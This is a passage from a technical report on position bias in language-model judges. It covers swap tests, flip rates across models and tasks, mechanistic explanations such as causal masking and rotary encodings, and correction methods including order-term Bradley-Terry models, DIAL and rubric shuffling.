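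Position bias doesn't cancel if one model's answers always appear in the same position. If the first judge from the example compares two equally good models, each wins 35 of the 70 consistent pairs. On the other 30, the model shown second wins 22 and the model shown first wins 8. The model shown second therefore wins 57 to 43, and this false lead looks more certain as more questions are added. Swapping the models' positions reverses the score.

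Some leaderboards compare every model with one fixed baseline. If the baseline always comes first and the judge favours the second answer, every challenger's win rate will be too high, though their ranking may still be correct. The bias mostly decides close calls, so a model about as good as the baseline gains more from it than one that is clearly better or worse. This makes the gaps between models unreliable, and a model slightly worse than the baseline may appear to beat it.

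### Benchmarks that always put the right answer first

A benchmark for judges consists of pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. If the better answer always comes first, a bias toward the first position inflates a judge's score.

The order of the answers can change a judge's score even when the judge and the answers stay the same. Suppose the judge in the example is right on 60 of its 70 consistent pairs. If the benchmark always shows the better answer first, the judge also gets the 8 always-first pairs right and scores 68%. If the better answer always comes second, the judge gets the 22 always-second pairs right and scores 82%. If the better answers are split evenly between the two positions, the expected score is 75%.

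Norman and colleagues report that the standard program for loading RewardBench, a widely used set of 2,981 pairs, always puts the better answer first. The same is true of the published data for CALM, the collection of bias tests that Lukassen and colleagues started from. Both teams shuffled the order before testing their judges.

A Cohen's kappa of exactly zero for a whole group of judges is a sign that nobody shuffled the pairs, a mistake that is easy to miss from raw accuracy alone. Kappa corrects agreement for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. When the correct label is "A" for every pair, a judge that says "A" 90% of the time agrees with the labels 90% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is also 90%, because every "A" matches, so kappa is zero. The same holds for every other judge,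 however good. After Norman and colleagues shuffled the pairs, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

### Effects on training rewards

When developers train a model on a judge's choices, the verdicts that depend on order become wrong or arbitrary labels. If the judge from the example sees each pair in only one order, this affects 30 labels in every 100. Shuffling the order turns most of these errors into noise, which makes training less efficient. Without shuffling, the errors can favor one side. If the newer version of a model always supplies the second answer, 22 of the labels favor the newer version regardless of which answer was better, and only 8 favor the older one.

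A judge's position bias can also distort training when the verdict stays the same. Typed decision models return a probability, which a developer may use directly as the reward. For the typical model that Lukassen and colleagues tested, swapping the answers changed the verdict about as often as it moved the probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. Moving an answer to second place raised its average probability by 0.08 with Kev 4B and lowered it by 0.12 with Solar Decide. An ordinary swap test counts only changed verdicts and would miss most of these shifts, so anyone who trains on probabilities should compare them in both orders.

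The shifts matter most when the answers in training are of similar quality. If one answer deserves a reward 0.05 higher than another, but appears in a position that lowers its reward by 0.12, training will favour the worse answer.

### Whether the new figures apply to the last speaker in a debate

The three large tests from 2026 used finished answers that don't reply to one another, so they measure the effect of presentation order but don't show how a current model treats the last speaker in a debate.

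The nearest evidence comes from the four detective debates, in which six language models, including GPT-5.4, gave the second speaker 15 of 24 verdicts. This result is consistent with either a moderate preference for the last speaker or no preference.

A low flip rate on pairs of answers doesn't show whether a judge favours the last speaker in a debate, since GPT-4 favoured the first of two answers but the last of four debating teams. A judge such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose verdicts on finished answers hardly depend on order, might still give too much credit to a rebuttal that nobody had the chance to answer.

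## Why order tips a model's verdict

Swapping the order of two answers seldom changes a verdict when one is clearly better. Order matters mostly in close calls, where a slight bias towards one position can decide the outcome. This bias comes partly from how language models process text and partly from what they learned in training. Researchers have traced some of it inside open models, but almost none of that work used debates.

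### Close calls

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran swap tests on 15 judges. On MT-Bench, each judge compared the answers of 30 models with those of a fixed baseline model. They defined a model's quality gap as the distance between its win rate against the baseline and 50%, counting ties and flipped pairs as half a win. Every judge tended to be more consistent when the gap was larger, although there were many exceptions. The length of the answers and of the whole prompt made little difference.

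Some of this pattern follows from how the win rate is defined. A flipped pair counts as half a win for each side, so flips move the win rate towards 50%. A model can reach a 90% win rate only if at least 80% of its pairs are consistent. Frequent flips therefore produce small gaps in win rate even between answers of very different quality.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) avoided this problem by taking the quality gap from human ratings. The study used 200 reading passages, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays with human scores from 1 to 6. Six language-model judges compared pairs of texts in both orders. The table shows flip rates for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap and the quarter with the largest.

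| Judge | Passages, smallest gap | Passages, largest gap | Essays, smallest gap | Essays, largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% | 38% | 16% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 30% | 8% | 35% | 6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27% | 3% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91% | 54% | 81% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 4% | 22% | 5% |

Flips on close pairs did little harm to the overall rankings. Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78% of all passage pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 22%, but their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). A judge's consistency on the pairs with the largest gap predicted the quality of its ranking much better than its overall flip rate did. But a debate usually gets a single verdict, so there are no other comparisons to average out an error.

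A judge's own confidence also helps to identify close calls. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option, by making changes to the prompt that should not have mattered. Of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, 30% flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. These figures combine order swaps with several other changes, such as a note claiming that most people prefer one answer, so they don't measure the effect of order alone.

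### How a small push decides a near-tie

A simple model shows why close calls are the ones that flip. Suppose a judge compares Ada's and Ben's written statements about the high street. Let *d* be how much better the judge finds Ada's statement, measured in log-odds, where 0 means an even chance and positive numbers favour Ada. Suppose also that the statement shown first gains 0.5. The judge's log-odds for Ada are then *x* = *d* + 0.5 when her statement comes first and *x* = *d* − 0.5 when it comes second. The judge chooses her with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

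| Ada's lead (*d*) | Probability of choosing Ada, hers first | Probability of choosing Ada, hers second | More likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 43% | Ada, then Ben |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | Ada both times |
| 3 | 97% | 92% | Ada both times |

The push is the same in every row, but it changes the winner only in the first. If a judge always gives the more likely verdict, swapping the order changes its verdict only when *d* lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In those cases, it gives the first statement a probability of at most 73%, so a swap won't change any verdict with a higher probability.

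This fits the link with confidence in typed decision models, but not perfectly. A verdict with a probability above 0.9 flips only if the push is at least 1.1, more than twice the size of the one in the example. If the push were that strong in every comparison, far more of the less confident verdicts would flip, so its strength must vary between comparisons.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of what happened in the 22 championship debates, where GPT-4 gave Closing Opposition, the last team to speak, 85% of its verdicts. If GPT-4's ratings of the four teams varied randomly from debate to debate, and the last team always received a fixed bonus, that bonus would have to be a little over twice the standard deviation of the ratings to produce this result. So either GPT-4 saw little difference between the teams, or speaking last had a strong effect on its ratings.

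### Attention, the causal mask and distance

A language model processes text in a stack of layers and represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called *attention* updates each token's numbers by mixing in information from other tokens. The model calculates a score for each pair of tokens, and a higher score gives the other token a larger share of the mix.

Models that generate text also use a *causal mask*, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The mask is necessary because the model learns by predicting the next token and could otherwise look ahead to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the mask as turning the connections between tokens into a one-way graph.

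A judge model processes the second of two statements in the context of the first, but processes the first without the second. Its verdict comes after both and can draw on either. Swapping the statements therefore changes how the model represents each one, even though the wording stays the same.

The scores also depend on how far apart two tokens are, through *position encodings*. The most popular kind, rotary position encoding (RoPE), rotates the numbers for each token by an angle that depends on its place in the text. As a result, two tokens tend to get a lower score when they are far apart.

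*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out mathematically how these two parts interact. A three-token text is enough to show the effect of the mask. Suppose each token gives equal attention to itself and to each earlier token. The table shows how much each token contributes to the third one as the number of layers grows.

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
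|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

The first token gains influence because its information reaches the third token both directly and through the second, which already contains some of it. Wu and colleagues proved that in a network made only of such attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text. Its share doesn't get that high in real models, partly because they also carry each token's own information directly from layer to layer, which the proof leaves out.

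Position encodings work against the mask. In the simplest kind, the attention score falls by a fixed amount *m* for every token of distance. After *t* layers, the most influential text is about *t* / (e^*m* − 1) tokens back. With *m* = 0.1, that is about 95 tokens in a 10-layer network and 380 in a 40-layer one. A stronger distance penalty therefore favours recent text, while more layers favour earlier text. RoPE has the same trade-off, but its penalty is much weaker.

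Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small networks that had to look up an item in a list of eight. When the correct item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, networks with more layers favoured early items more strongly, and position encodings reduced this bias. When the correct item always came first or last in the training lists, networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends over the middle, which shows that training data can add a bias of its own.

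Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same two effects in a full-sized model in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through the list. They then repeated the test with attention between the documents blocked but RoPE still in place. They concluded from the difference that causal attention generally favours early documents and RoPE generally favours late ones.

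They also showed that only the mask and the position encodings make the standard design treat a text differently because of its place. When they changed both so that neither depended on the order of the documents, the order could no longer affect the output, and the position bias disappeared. But an operator can't tell from this which position a given judge will favour.

### Why the direction varies

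Larger models might favour early text because they usually have more layers. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they used models of different sizes as judges. Qwen-1.5-4B chose the better answer in 29.5% of pairs when it came first and in 76.6% when it came second. For the larger Qwen-1.5-110B, the figures were 87.2% and 75.7%. But two Llama-3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, leaned towards the first answer by less than two percentage points. The models also differed in their training, so the comparison can't show that the number of layers was responsible.

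Brocai and Becker's study provides a clearer test, because the same models judged two kinds of text. When GPT-5.4-mini flipped, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases on reading passages but only 3% on essays. Ministral-3-14B changed almost as much, from 89% to 2%. Each model's architecture was the same for both kinds of text, so the direction of the bias must also depend on something else, such as the question, the kind of text or what the model had learned about similar tasks.

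*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found different patterns in two other tasks. Models generally did best on multiple-choice questions when the correct option came first. When they had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, most did better if that document was near the beginning or the end.

The size of the bias also depended on how the model answered. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy differed between its best and worst positions. No model used its extended reasoning mode.

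| Model | Answer at once | Answer at once, after five examples | Reason step by step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference for most models, though not for GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2. The benefit varied by language. With the same step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's difference was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English but 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's difference stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages.

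Extended reasoning helped further, making DeepSeek-V3.2 almost equally accurate wherever the correct option or document appeared. Li and colleagues looked at 65 document questions on which reasoning had improved the results. In about two thirds, the model had done better at comparing conflicting documents or at finding the relevant one. The causal mask may explain why reasoning helps. The reasoning comes after all the documents, so it can draw on every one and restate an early point shortly before the answer.

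Reasoning may not help as much in debates. In Liu and colleagues' pilot, asking GPT-3.5 for an analysis first may have added a new bias. But GPT-3.5 is a much older model, and it wrote its analysis as ordinary text rather than extended reasoning.

### Readings from inside open judges

If a model's weights are public, researchers can record its *activations*, the numbers it calculates while processing a text. They can also change these numbers and see whether the verdict changes.

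Each layer of a model contains several attention calculations, called heads, that run side by side. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) switched off heads in 41 open judges. Switching off the few heads with the most influence on position bias reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. When they picked heads using one set of answer pairs and tested them on others, the reduction was 51%.

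The researchers intervened in the judges, so their results are evidence that a small part of each model causes much of its position bias. This holds for more than one kind of material. The rest of the bias must arise in other ways.

A judge's activations can also show that its verdict is likely to flip before anyone swaps the answers. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four open judges compare pairs of answers. They recorded each judge's activations just before its verdict in the first order, and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the verdict would change after a swap. When making a prediction, the classifier had no information from the second order.

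They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair that flips gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they predicted flips from the judge's stated confidence, its verdict, how strongly it favoured that verdict over the alternative, and the lengths of the answers.

| Judge | Flip rate, JudgeBench | AUROC from activations | AUROC from the other signals | AUROC from activations, MT-Bench |
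|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 0.762 | 0.668 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.850 | 0.776 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.621 | 0.508 | 0.734 |

The last column is the most encouraging for practical use because the classifier was trained on JudgeBench and applied to MT-Bench without adjustment. On 100 pairs, repeating the same prompt changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge, so the flips were not random noise.

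Flips were again more common where the judge had trouble telling the answers apart. The first verdict was correct 47% to 51% of the time on pairs that flipped, which is about chance, and 60% to 69% of the time on the other pairs.

It is less clear what the classifier detects. The activations added between 0.06 and 0.11 to the other signals, but they should have added little if only closeness mattered and the judge's preference at the moment of the verdict measured it well. They may contain information about the push itself, or they may measure closeness better than that preference does. These judges wrote some reasoning before the verdict, so they may have looked sure of a choice that had been close a few sentences earlier.

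The method has several limits. The four judges are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and three belong to the same family. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, the predictions on JudgeBench were only moderately better than guessing. The classifier shows that the activations contain information about flips, but not that the judge uses it. An operator who can use a judge only through a company's service can't record its activations, so the swap test remains their only option.

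### Learned preferences for labels

A model gives its verdict as text, such as "A" or "Con", and it has learned from its training data how likely different words are in different contexts. If it tends to write "B" at the end of such a prompt, that tendency adds to the log-odds just as a favoured position does. This can change the verdict when the two sides are close, but not when one is clearly better.

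The examples in a prompt can strengthen such a preference. In Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the five worked examples greatly increased the bias of Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers suggest that the examples may have favoured certain labels. But option (A) always came first and option (D) last, so a preference for a letter looks the same as a preference for a position.

Liu and colleagues found better evidence by swapping the sides' names, which revealed that GPT-4 strongly favoured the word "Con". The model may have learned this from real debates. Con won more often than Pro on debate.org, and training data drawn from much of the internet may well include debates like these. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the preference for "B" over "A".

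### What carries over to debates

Most of these explanations come from studies of judges that compared finished answers, or of models doing other tasks. Only the effect of labels has been shown directly in debate verdicts.

| Explanation | Evidence from debate verdicts | Evidence from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Labels push the verdict | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed verdicts when only the labels changed | Multiple-choice questions and pairs of answers |
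| Close calls flip most | Not tested | Pairs of answers, reading passages and essays |
| The causal mask favours early text, and position encodings favour late text | Not tested | Proofs, small networks and document search |
| A few attention heads carry much of the bias | Not tested | Pairs of answers, in 41 open judges |

The architecture is a particularly weak explanation for GPT-4's verdicts, because it can account for a bias toward either the first or the last position. GPT-4 favoured the first of two answers, which fits the causal mask, and the last of four debating teams, which fits position encodings. A debate transcript is much longer than a pair of answers, so distance might matter more there, but nobody predicted this difference. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so no outside researcher can check which parts of the model were responsible.

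With an open judge, a researcher could test this more directly by giving it the 22 championship debates and checking whether it also favours Closing Opposition. If it does, the researcher could find the attention heads that produce its position bias on pairs of answers, switch them off and run the debates again. If the preference for the last team mostly disappeared, the judge had probably favoured late text. If it remained, the more likely cause would be the content of the last speech, including rebuttals that no other team had a chance to answer.

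## Judging in both orders and correcting the result

An operator can remove most of the effect of presentation order, without knowing its cause, by having the judge compare every pair in both orders. This doubles the number of judgments, and the two verdicts on a pair sometimes disagree. The operator can then call the disagreement a tie, average the judge's scores or probabilities, or send the pair to a person. With enough comparisons, the operator can also estimate the order effect and subtract it. These methods only work for answers that can be shown in either order, so they don't apply to speeches that reply to one another.

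### Ties, averages and referral

The judge from the earlier example chose the same answer in both orders for 70 of 100 pairs and was right about 60 of those 70. Its verdict on the other 30 pairs changed with the order.

| Treatment of the 30 pairs | Judgments needed | Result for all 100 pairs | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in one random order only | 100 | About 75 right, 25 wrong | Nobody knows which verdicts depended on order |
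| Call them ties | 200 | 60 right, 10 wrong, 30 ties | Loses any slight preference the judge had |
| Average the scores or probabilities | 200 | 60 right, 10 wrong, 30 less certain verdicts, few ties | The judge must return informative numbers |
| Send them to people | 200, plus 30 by people | 60 right, 10 wrong, 30 human verdicts | People's time |

If a tie counts as half a point, calling the 30 pairs ties gives a score of 75, the same as the expected score from judging each pair once in a random order. The benefit is that the operator knows which verdicts to distrust. But ties can make a judge look better than it is. If only decisive verdicts count, this judge scores 60 out of 70, or 86%, although it left 30 pairs undecided. Anyone who reports accuracy this way should report the tie rate too.

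Averaging uses more of the judge's output. Suppose a judge scores Ada's and Ben's written statements from 1 to 10 and gives two extra points to whichever comes first.

| | Ada's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's statement first | 8 | 7 |
| Ben's statement first | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 7 | 8 |

The two verdicts disagree, but the averages favour Ben by one point. That is also his lead without the bonus, because each average includes half the same bonus. The bonuses cancel exactly only if both statements gain equally from coming first. If Ben's gained four points and Ada's two, his lead in the averages would be one point too large.

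Averaging leaves the judge's own preference, which may be wrong. If the judge can barely tell the statements apart, its one-point lead for Ben is close to a guess, and removing the bonus doesn't improve the guess. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the two probabilities from each of their typed decision models, which removed the position bias by construction but changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points.

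Averaging also leaves in place biases that don't depend on order. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, one padded with authoritative-sounding phrases. The model chose the padded answer every time. In their main test, judges had to find the five best of 30 answers. A majority vote over both orders found 61% of them, the same as without the vote, because voting didn't correct the bias toward elaborate answers.

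Many judges don't return usable probabilities. According to *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026), Anthropic provides none for its models' words, and OpenAI provides none for GPT-6 Luna when it reasons before answering. When Luna judged without reasoning which of two European parties was further to the right, 74% of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99. If such a judge gives an answer 0.99 in one order and 0.01 in the other, the average is 0.50, which is no more informative than a tie. The operator can instead ask for scores, or repeat the comparison several times in each order and count the wins.

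### How much each step helped

Wang and colleagues, who showed that the order of the answers could reverse a comparison between ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, also tested a procedure for correcting this bias. The judge explains its evaluation, then scores each answer. It does this three times in each order, and the answer with the higher average over the six replies wins. People then decide the questions on which the replies disagree most.

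Three of the researchers judged the same 80 questions, and their majority verdict (win, tie or loss) served as the reference. The table shows how often each method agreed with that verdict and how much the method cost at 2023 prices.

| Method | GPT-4 | Cost | ChatGPT | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then an explanation | 52.7% | $2.00 | 44.4% | $0.10 |
| Explanation first, then scores | 56.5% | $2.00 | 52.6% | $0.10 |
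| Average of three such replies, one order | 58.7% | $3.19 | 53.2% | $0.17 |
| Average of six such replies, one order | 60.9% | $6.38 | 55.6% | $0.34 |
| Average of three such replies in each order | 62.5% | $6.38 | 58.7% | $0.34 |
| The same, with people deciding 20% of questions | 73.8% | $23.10 | 71.3% | $18.30 |

Collecting three replies in each order instead of six in one order, at the same cost, added 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT, or about one question and two or three questions out of 80. Chance could explain differences that small. Most of the automatic improvement came from asking for explanations first and averaging several replies. The stronger reason to swap is that it keeps either model from gaining an advantage from its position.

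Wang and colleagues had people judge the 16 questions on which the six verdicts varied most. They measured the variation by entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of verdicts that were wins, ties or losses. Entropy is 0 when all six verdicts are the same, 0.45 when one differs from the other five, and 1.10 when there are two of each.

This raised GPT-4's score from 50 to 59 out of 80. Because the people's majority was also the reference, every referred question counted as correct, so GPT-4 must have been wrong on 9 of those 16 questions (56%), compared with 21 of the other 64 (33%). Sixteen questions picked at random would have included about six errors, so the selection did better than chance, but it missed most of the errors.

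People found the questions hard too. On average, each of the three researchers agreed with the majority only 72% of the time, even though their own vote counted towards it. A pair referred to people therefore needs more than one judge if the verdict matters.

### A model with an order term

An operator with many comparisons can estimate how much the order contributes. The standard method comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, where home advantage in sport poses the same problem. In the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, each competitor has a quality score, and the difference between two scores determines the odds that one beats the other. Davidson and Beaver added an order term in 1977. For a judge comparing answers, the model is:

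log-odds that the first answer wins = quality of the first − quality of the second + order effect

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A positive order effect favours the first place, and a negative one favours the second.

Suppose system A wins 45% of its comparisons with system B when A's answers come first and 75% when they come second. Let *d* be A's quality minus B's, and let *b* be the order effect.

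1. With A first, ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20, so *d* + *b* = −0.20.
2. With A second, ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10, so *d* − *b* = 1.10. The sign of *b* changes because the order effect now applies to B.
3. Half the sum gives *d* = 0.45, and half the difference gives *b* = −0.65.
4. Without the order effect, A would win 1 / (1 + e^(−0.45)) = 61% of the comparisons.

The judge favours the second position, and A is somewhat better than B. The simple average of 45% and 75% is 60%, so the model hardly changes the result here.

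The two methods differ more when the order effect is strong. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proved that under this model the average of the two probabilities always favors the same system as the corrected probability but lies closer to 50%, unless the systems are equally good or the order has no effect. *BayesJudge* estimated the order term for Claude Haiku 4.5 on summaries at −2.35, which equals an order effect of −4.7 here because that paper's formula doubles the term. With the same quality difference of 0.45, such a judge would choose A about 1% of the time when A comes first and 99% when it comes second. The average is 50.4%, which looks like a draw, but the corrected probability is still 61%.

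In practice, the operator could hardly recover that 61%. When order decides nearly every verdict, the quality difference shows up only in the rare exceptions. Even if the operator knew the order effect exactly, they would need about 24 times as many verdicts to measure the difference as precisely as with an unbiased judge. Changing the judge or the prompt would be better.

An operator who knows that the order term *b* is −0.65 can also save money by judging new pairs in only one order and adding 0.65 to the log-odds for the first answer. But this removes only the average effect of order, and the effect varies from pair to pair. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared similar corrections on multiple-choice questions. Dividing out a model's general preference for certain options mainly reduced its overall bias towards them, whereas combining the results from reversed orders mainly reduced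 the number of flips. A constant correction is therefore better suited to win rates over many questions than to individual verdicts.

The estimate also has to come from the same task as the judgments being corrected. Xu, Zeng and colleagues fitted order effects for 15 judges that compared lists of true and false statements. Claude Haiku 4.5's effect was close to zero on this task (+0.05) but −4.7 on the summaries. The other judges' effects ranged from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to +1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Free software can fit the model, including the R package that *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes.

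### When one system always comes first

If the operator always shows A first, they see only A's 45% win rate, and B looks better. If they always show A second, its 75% win rate greatly exaggerates its lead.

The model can't correct for this because it has one equation for two unknowns. The log-odds of −0.20 are equally consistent with a judge that has no position bias and finds B slightly better, with *d* = 0.45 and *b* = −0.65, and with *d* = −0.85 and *b* = 0.65. Judging more questions makes the 45% estimate more precise but doesn't help the operator choose between these explanations.

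Length bias has the same problem even when the operator uses both orders, because an answer's length stays the same in either position. Xu, Zeng and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't show how much of an answer's apparent quality comes from its length. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information. They could separate the effect of length from quality only by writing the same content in a short and a long version.

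With three or more systems, the operator can sometimes estimate the order effect even though each pair appears in only one order. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C, and A before C, and the log-odds that the first system wins are −0.20, −0.35 and 0.10. If order had no effect, the first two numbers would add up to the third, because A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C. They add up to −0.55 instead. That sum includes the order effect twice and the third number includes it once, so the order effect is −0.55 − 0.10 = −0.65.

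Cai and colleagues give a general rule for which sets of comparisons allow this calculation. A leaderboard that compares every model with the same baseline, always in first place, doesn't qualify because it has no such triangles. The calculation also assumes that quality differences add up exactly, so judging some pairs in both orders is safer.

### DIAL

Removing the order effect reveals what the judge prefers, but people may prefer something else. DIAL, the method of Cai and colleagues, addresses both problems when an operator wants to rank several systems:

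1. It estimates a separate order effect for each judge and removes it from that judge's ranking.
2. It finds the ranking that the corrected judges have in common.
3. It uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust that ranking. The adaptive version gives the human comparisons more weight when the judges' ranking predicts them badly.

Cai and colleagues tested it with more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three collections of answers that people had also compared. They started with 22 judges but dropped one that declared ties more than half the time. They also left out the other judges' ties, which made up 7% to 11% of the verdicts. They report that counting these ties as half wins led to the same conclusions.

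One test of DIAL used the five judges most sensitive to order and kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons, so nearly every pair appeared in only one order. Methods that ignored the order became much worse at predicting human choices, while DIAL stayed about as accurate as before. It also withstood eight artificial judges that chose the first answer 90% of the time, regardless of its content.

DIAL needs fewer human comparisons because it uses them only to adjust an existing ranking. In simulations with at most 200 human comparisons, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.98 for the version of DIAL that keeps the judges' ranking fixed and 0.75 for human comparisons alone. But the simulated people agreed perfectly with the judges' common ranking, which favours DIAL. On non-English prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the common ranking fitted real people's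 preferences poorly until the researchers recalculated it from those prompts alone.

DIAL also assumes that each judge has one constant order effect. In a simulation where the effect varied strongly between pairs of systems, the rank correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.93, still above the 0.89 for human comparisons alone. The method ranks systems over many questions and doesn't determine which system answered a particular question better.

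### Scoring each answer alone

Scoring each answer in a separate request avoids position bias. For 100 pairs, this takes 200 judgments, the same number as comparing each pair in both orders. But two good answers often get the same whole-number score, so ties are common.

Position can still matter within the prompt. Operators often give the judge a rubric, a list that describes what each score means. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that choosing a score from a rubric is like answering a multiple-choice question. They gave six open judges a five-point rubric in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in every place. A judge that ignored the order would choose each place 20% of the time. The table shows the results for four of the judges when they scored summaries.

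| Judge | Chose the first description | Chose the last description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

If the rubric lists scores from 1 to 5, Gemma-3-27B's preference for the last description raises scores, while GPT-OSS-20B's preference for the first lowers them. This bias probably shifts uncertain scores more than clear ones, so it could change which answer wins, whereas an equal shift to all scores would not.

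When a judge rated several criteria at once, such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion within the list also changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

These effects can change which answer wins. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues compared scores from the rubric's usual order with scores averaged over all ten orders, and which of four answers scored highest changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may be broken ties, since averaging produces finer scores than a single fixed order.

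Shuffling the rubric can reduce the bias with little extra computation. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three random orders achieved about two thirds of the improvement achieved with ten. Averaging raised agreement with people mainly for strongly biased judges. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

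### Choosing a method

| What the operator needs | What to do |
|---|---|
| One important verdict | Judge in both orders and send a disagreement to several people |
| A ranking of systems, with plenty of questions | Judge each question once, with every system first in half of its comparisons |
| A ranking of systems, with few questions | Judge in both orders and count disagreements as half a win each |
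| Win rates from a judge with a strong order effect | Use both orders and the model with an order term |
| A ranking that matches people's preferences | Add human comparisons, for example with DIAL |
| Rewards for training | Average the scores or probabilities from both orders |
| Scores for single answers | Shuffle the rubric and average over at least three orders |

When the aim is to rank systems, judging new questions often improves precision more than judging the same questions again in the other order. If the example judge compares two equally good systems, judging 100 questions in both orders gives a win rate with a standard error of 4.2 points. Judging 200 questions once each, half in each order, takes the same number of judgments and lowers the standard error to 3.5 points.

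Swapping the order of the answers only for near-ties is enough when the judge's confidence reliably predicts which verdicts will flip. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests of typed decision models, each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip, although this figure includes flips caused by several other changes to the prompt as well as by order. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4's scores were also relatively stable when the two answers were at least three points apart.

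To set the confidence limit, the operator can judge a few hundred pairs in both orders and find the level above which swapping the order rarely changes the verdict. If 30% of first verdicts fall below the limit and only those pairs are judged again, 100 pairs need 130 judgments instead of 200. This shortcut doesn't suit a judge that is nearly always certain, or one whose verdict changes with the order on most pairs. It also doesn't suit training rewards, because order can shift a confident judge's probability without changing its verdict.

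## Judging a long exchange speech by speech

Judging in both orders doesn't work for debates, but an operator can change how the judge reads the speeches. Liang and colleagues developed Debatrix, a method in which the model takes notes on one speech at a time and decides from the notes. On the 22 championship debates, Debatrix chose the four teams fairly evenly, whereas GPT-4, which read each debate in one go, nearly always chose the last team. But Debatrix ran on GPT-3.5, so the difference may come from the model, the method or both.

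### What long exchanges add

Most tests of position bias use short texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the average length of an MT-Bench answer as 194 tokens. The average championship debate has about 15,100. Chen and colleagues tested judges on research reports, stories and other long texts. Accuracy generally fell with length in three of their six collections, but some judges did better on the longer pieces of creative writing.

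Order often had a large effect. The table shows flip rates for six of the judges on two of the collections.

| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

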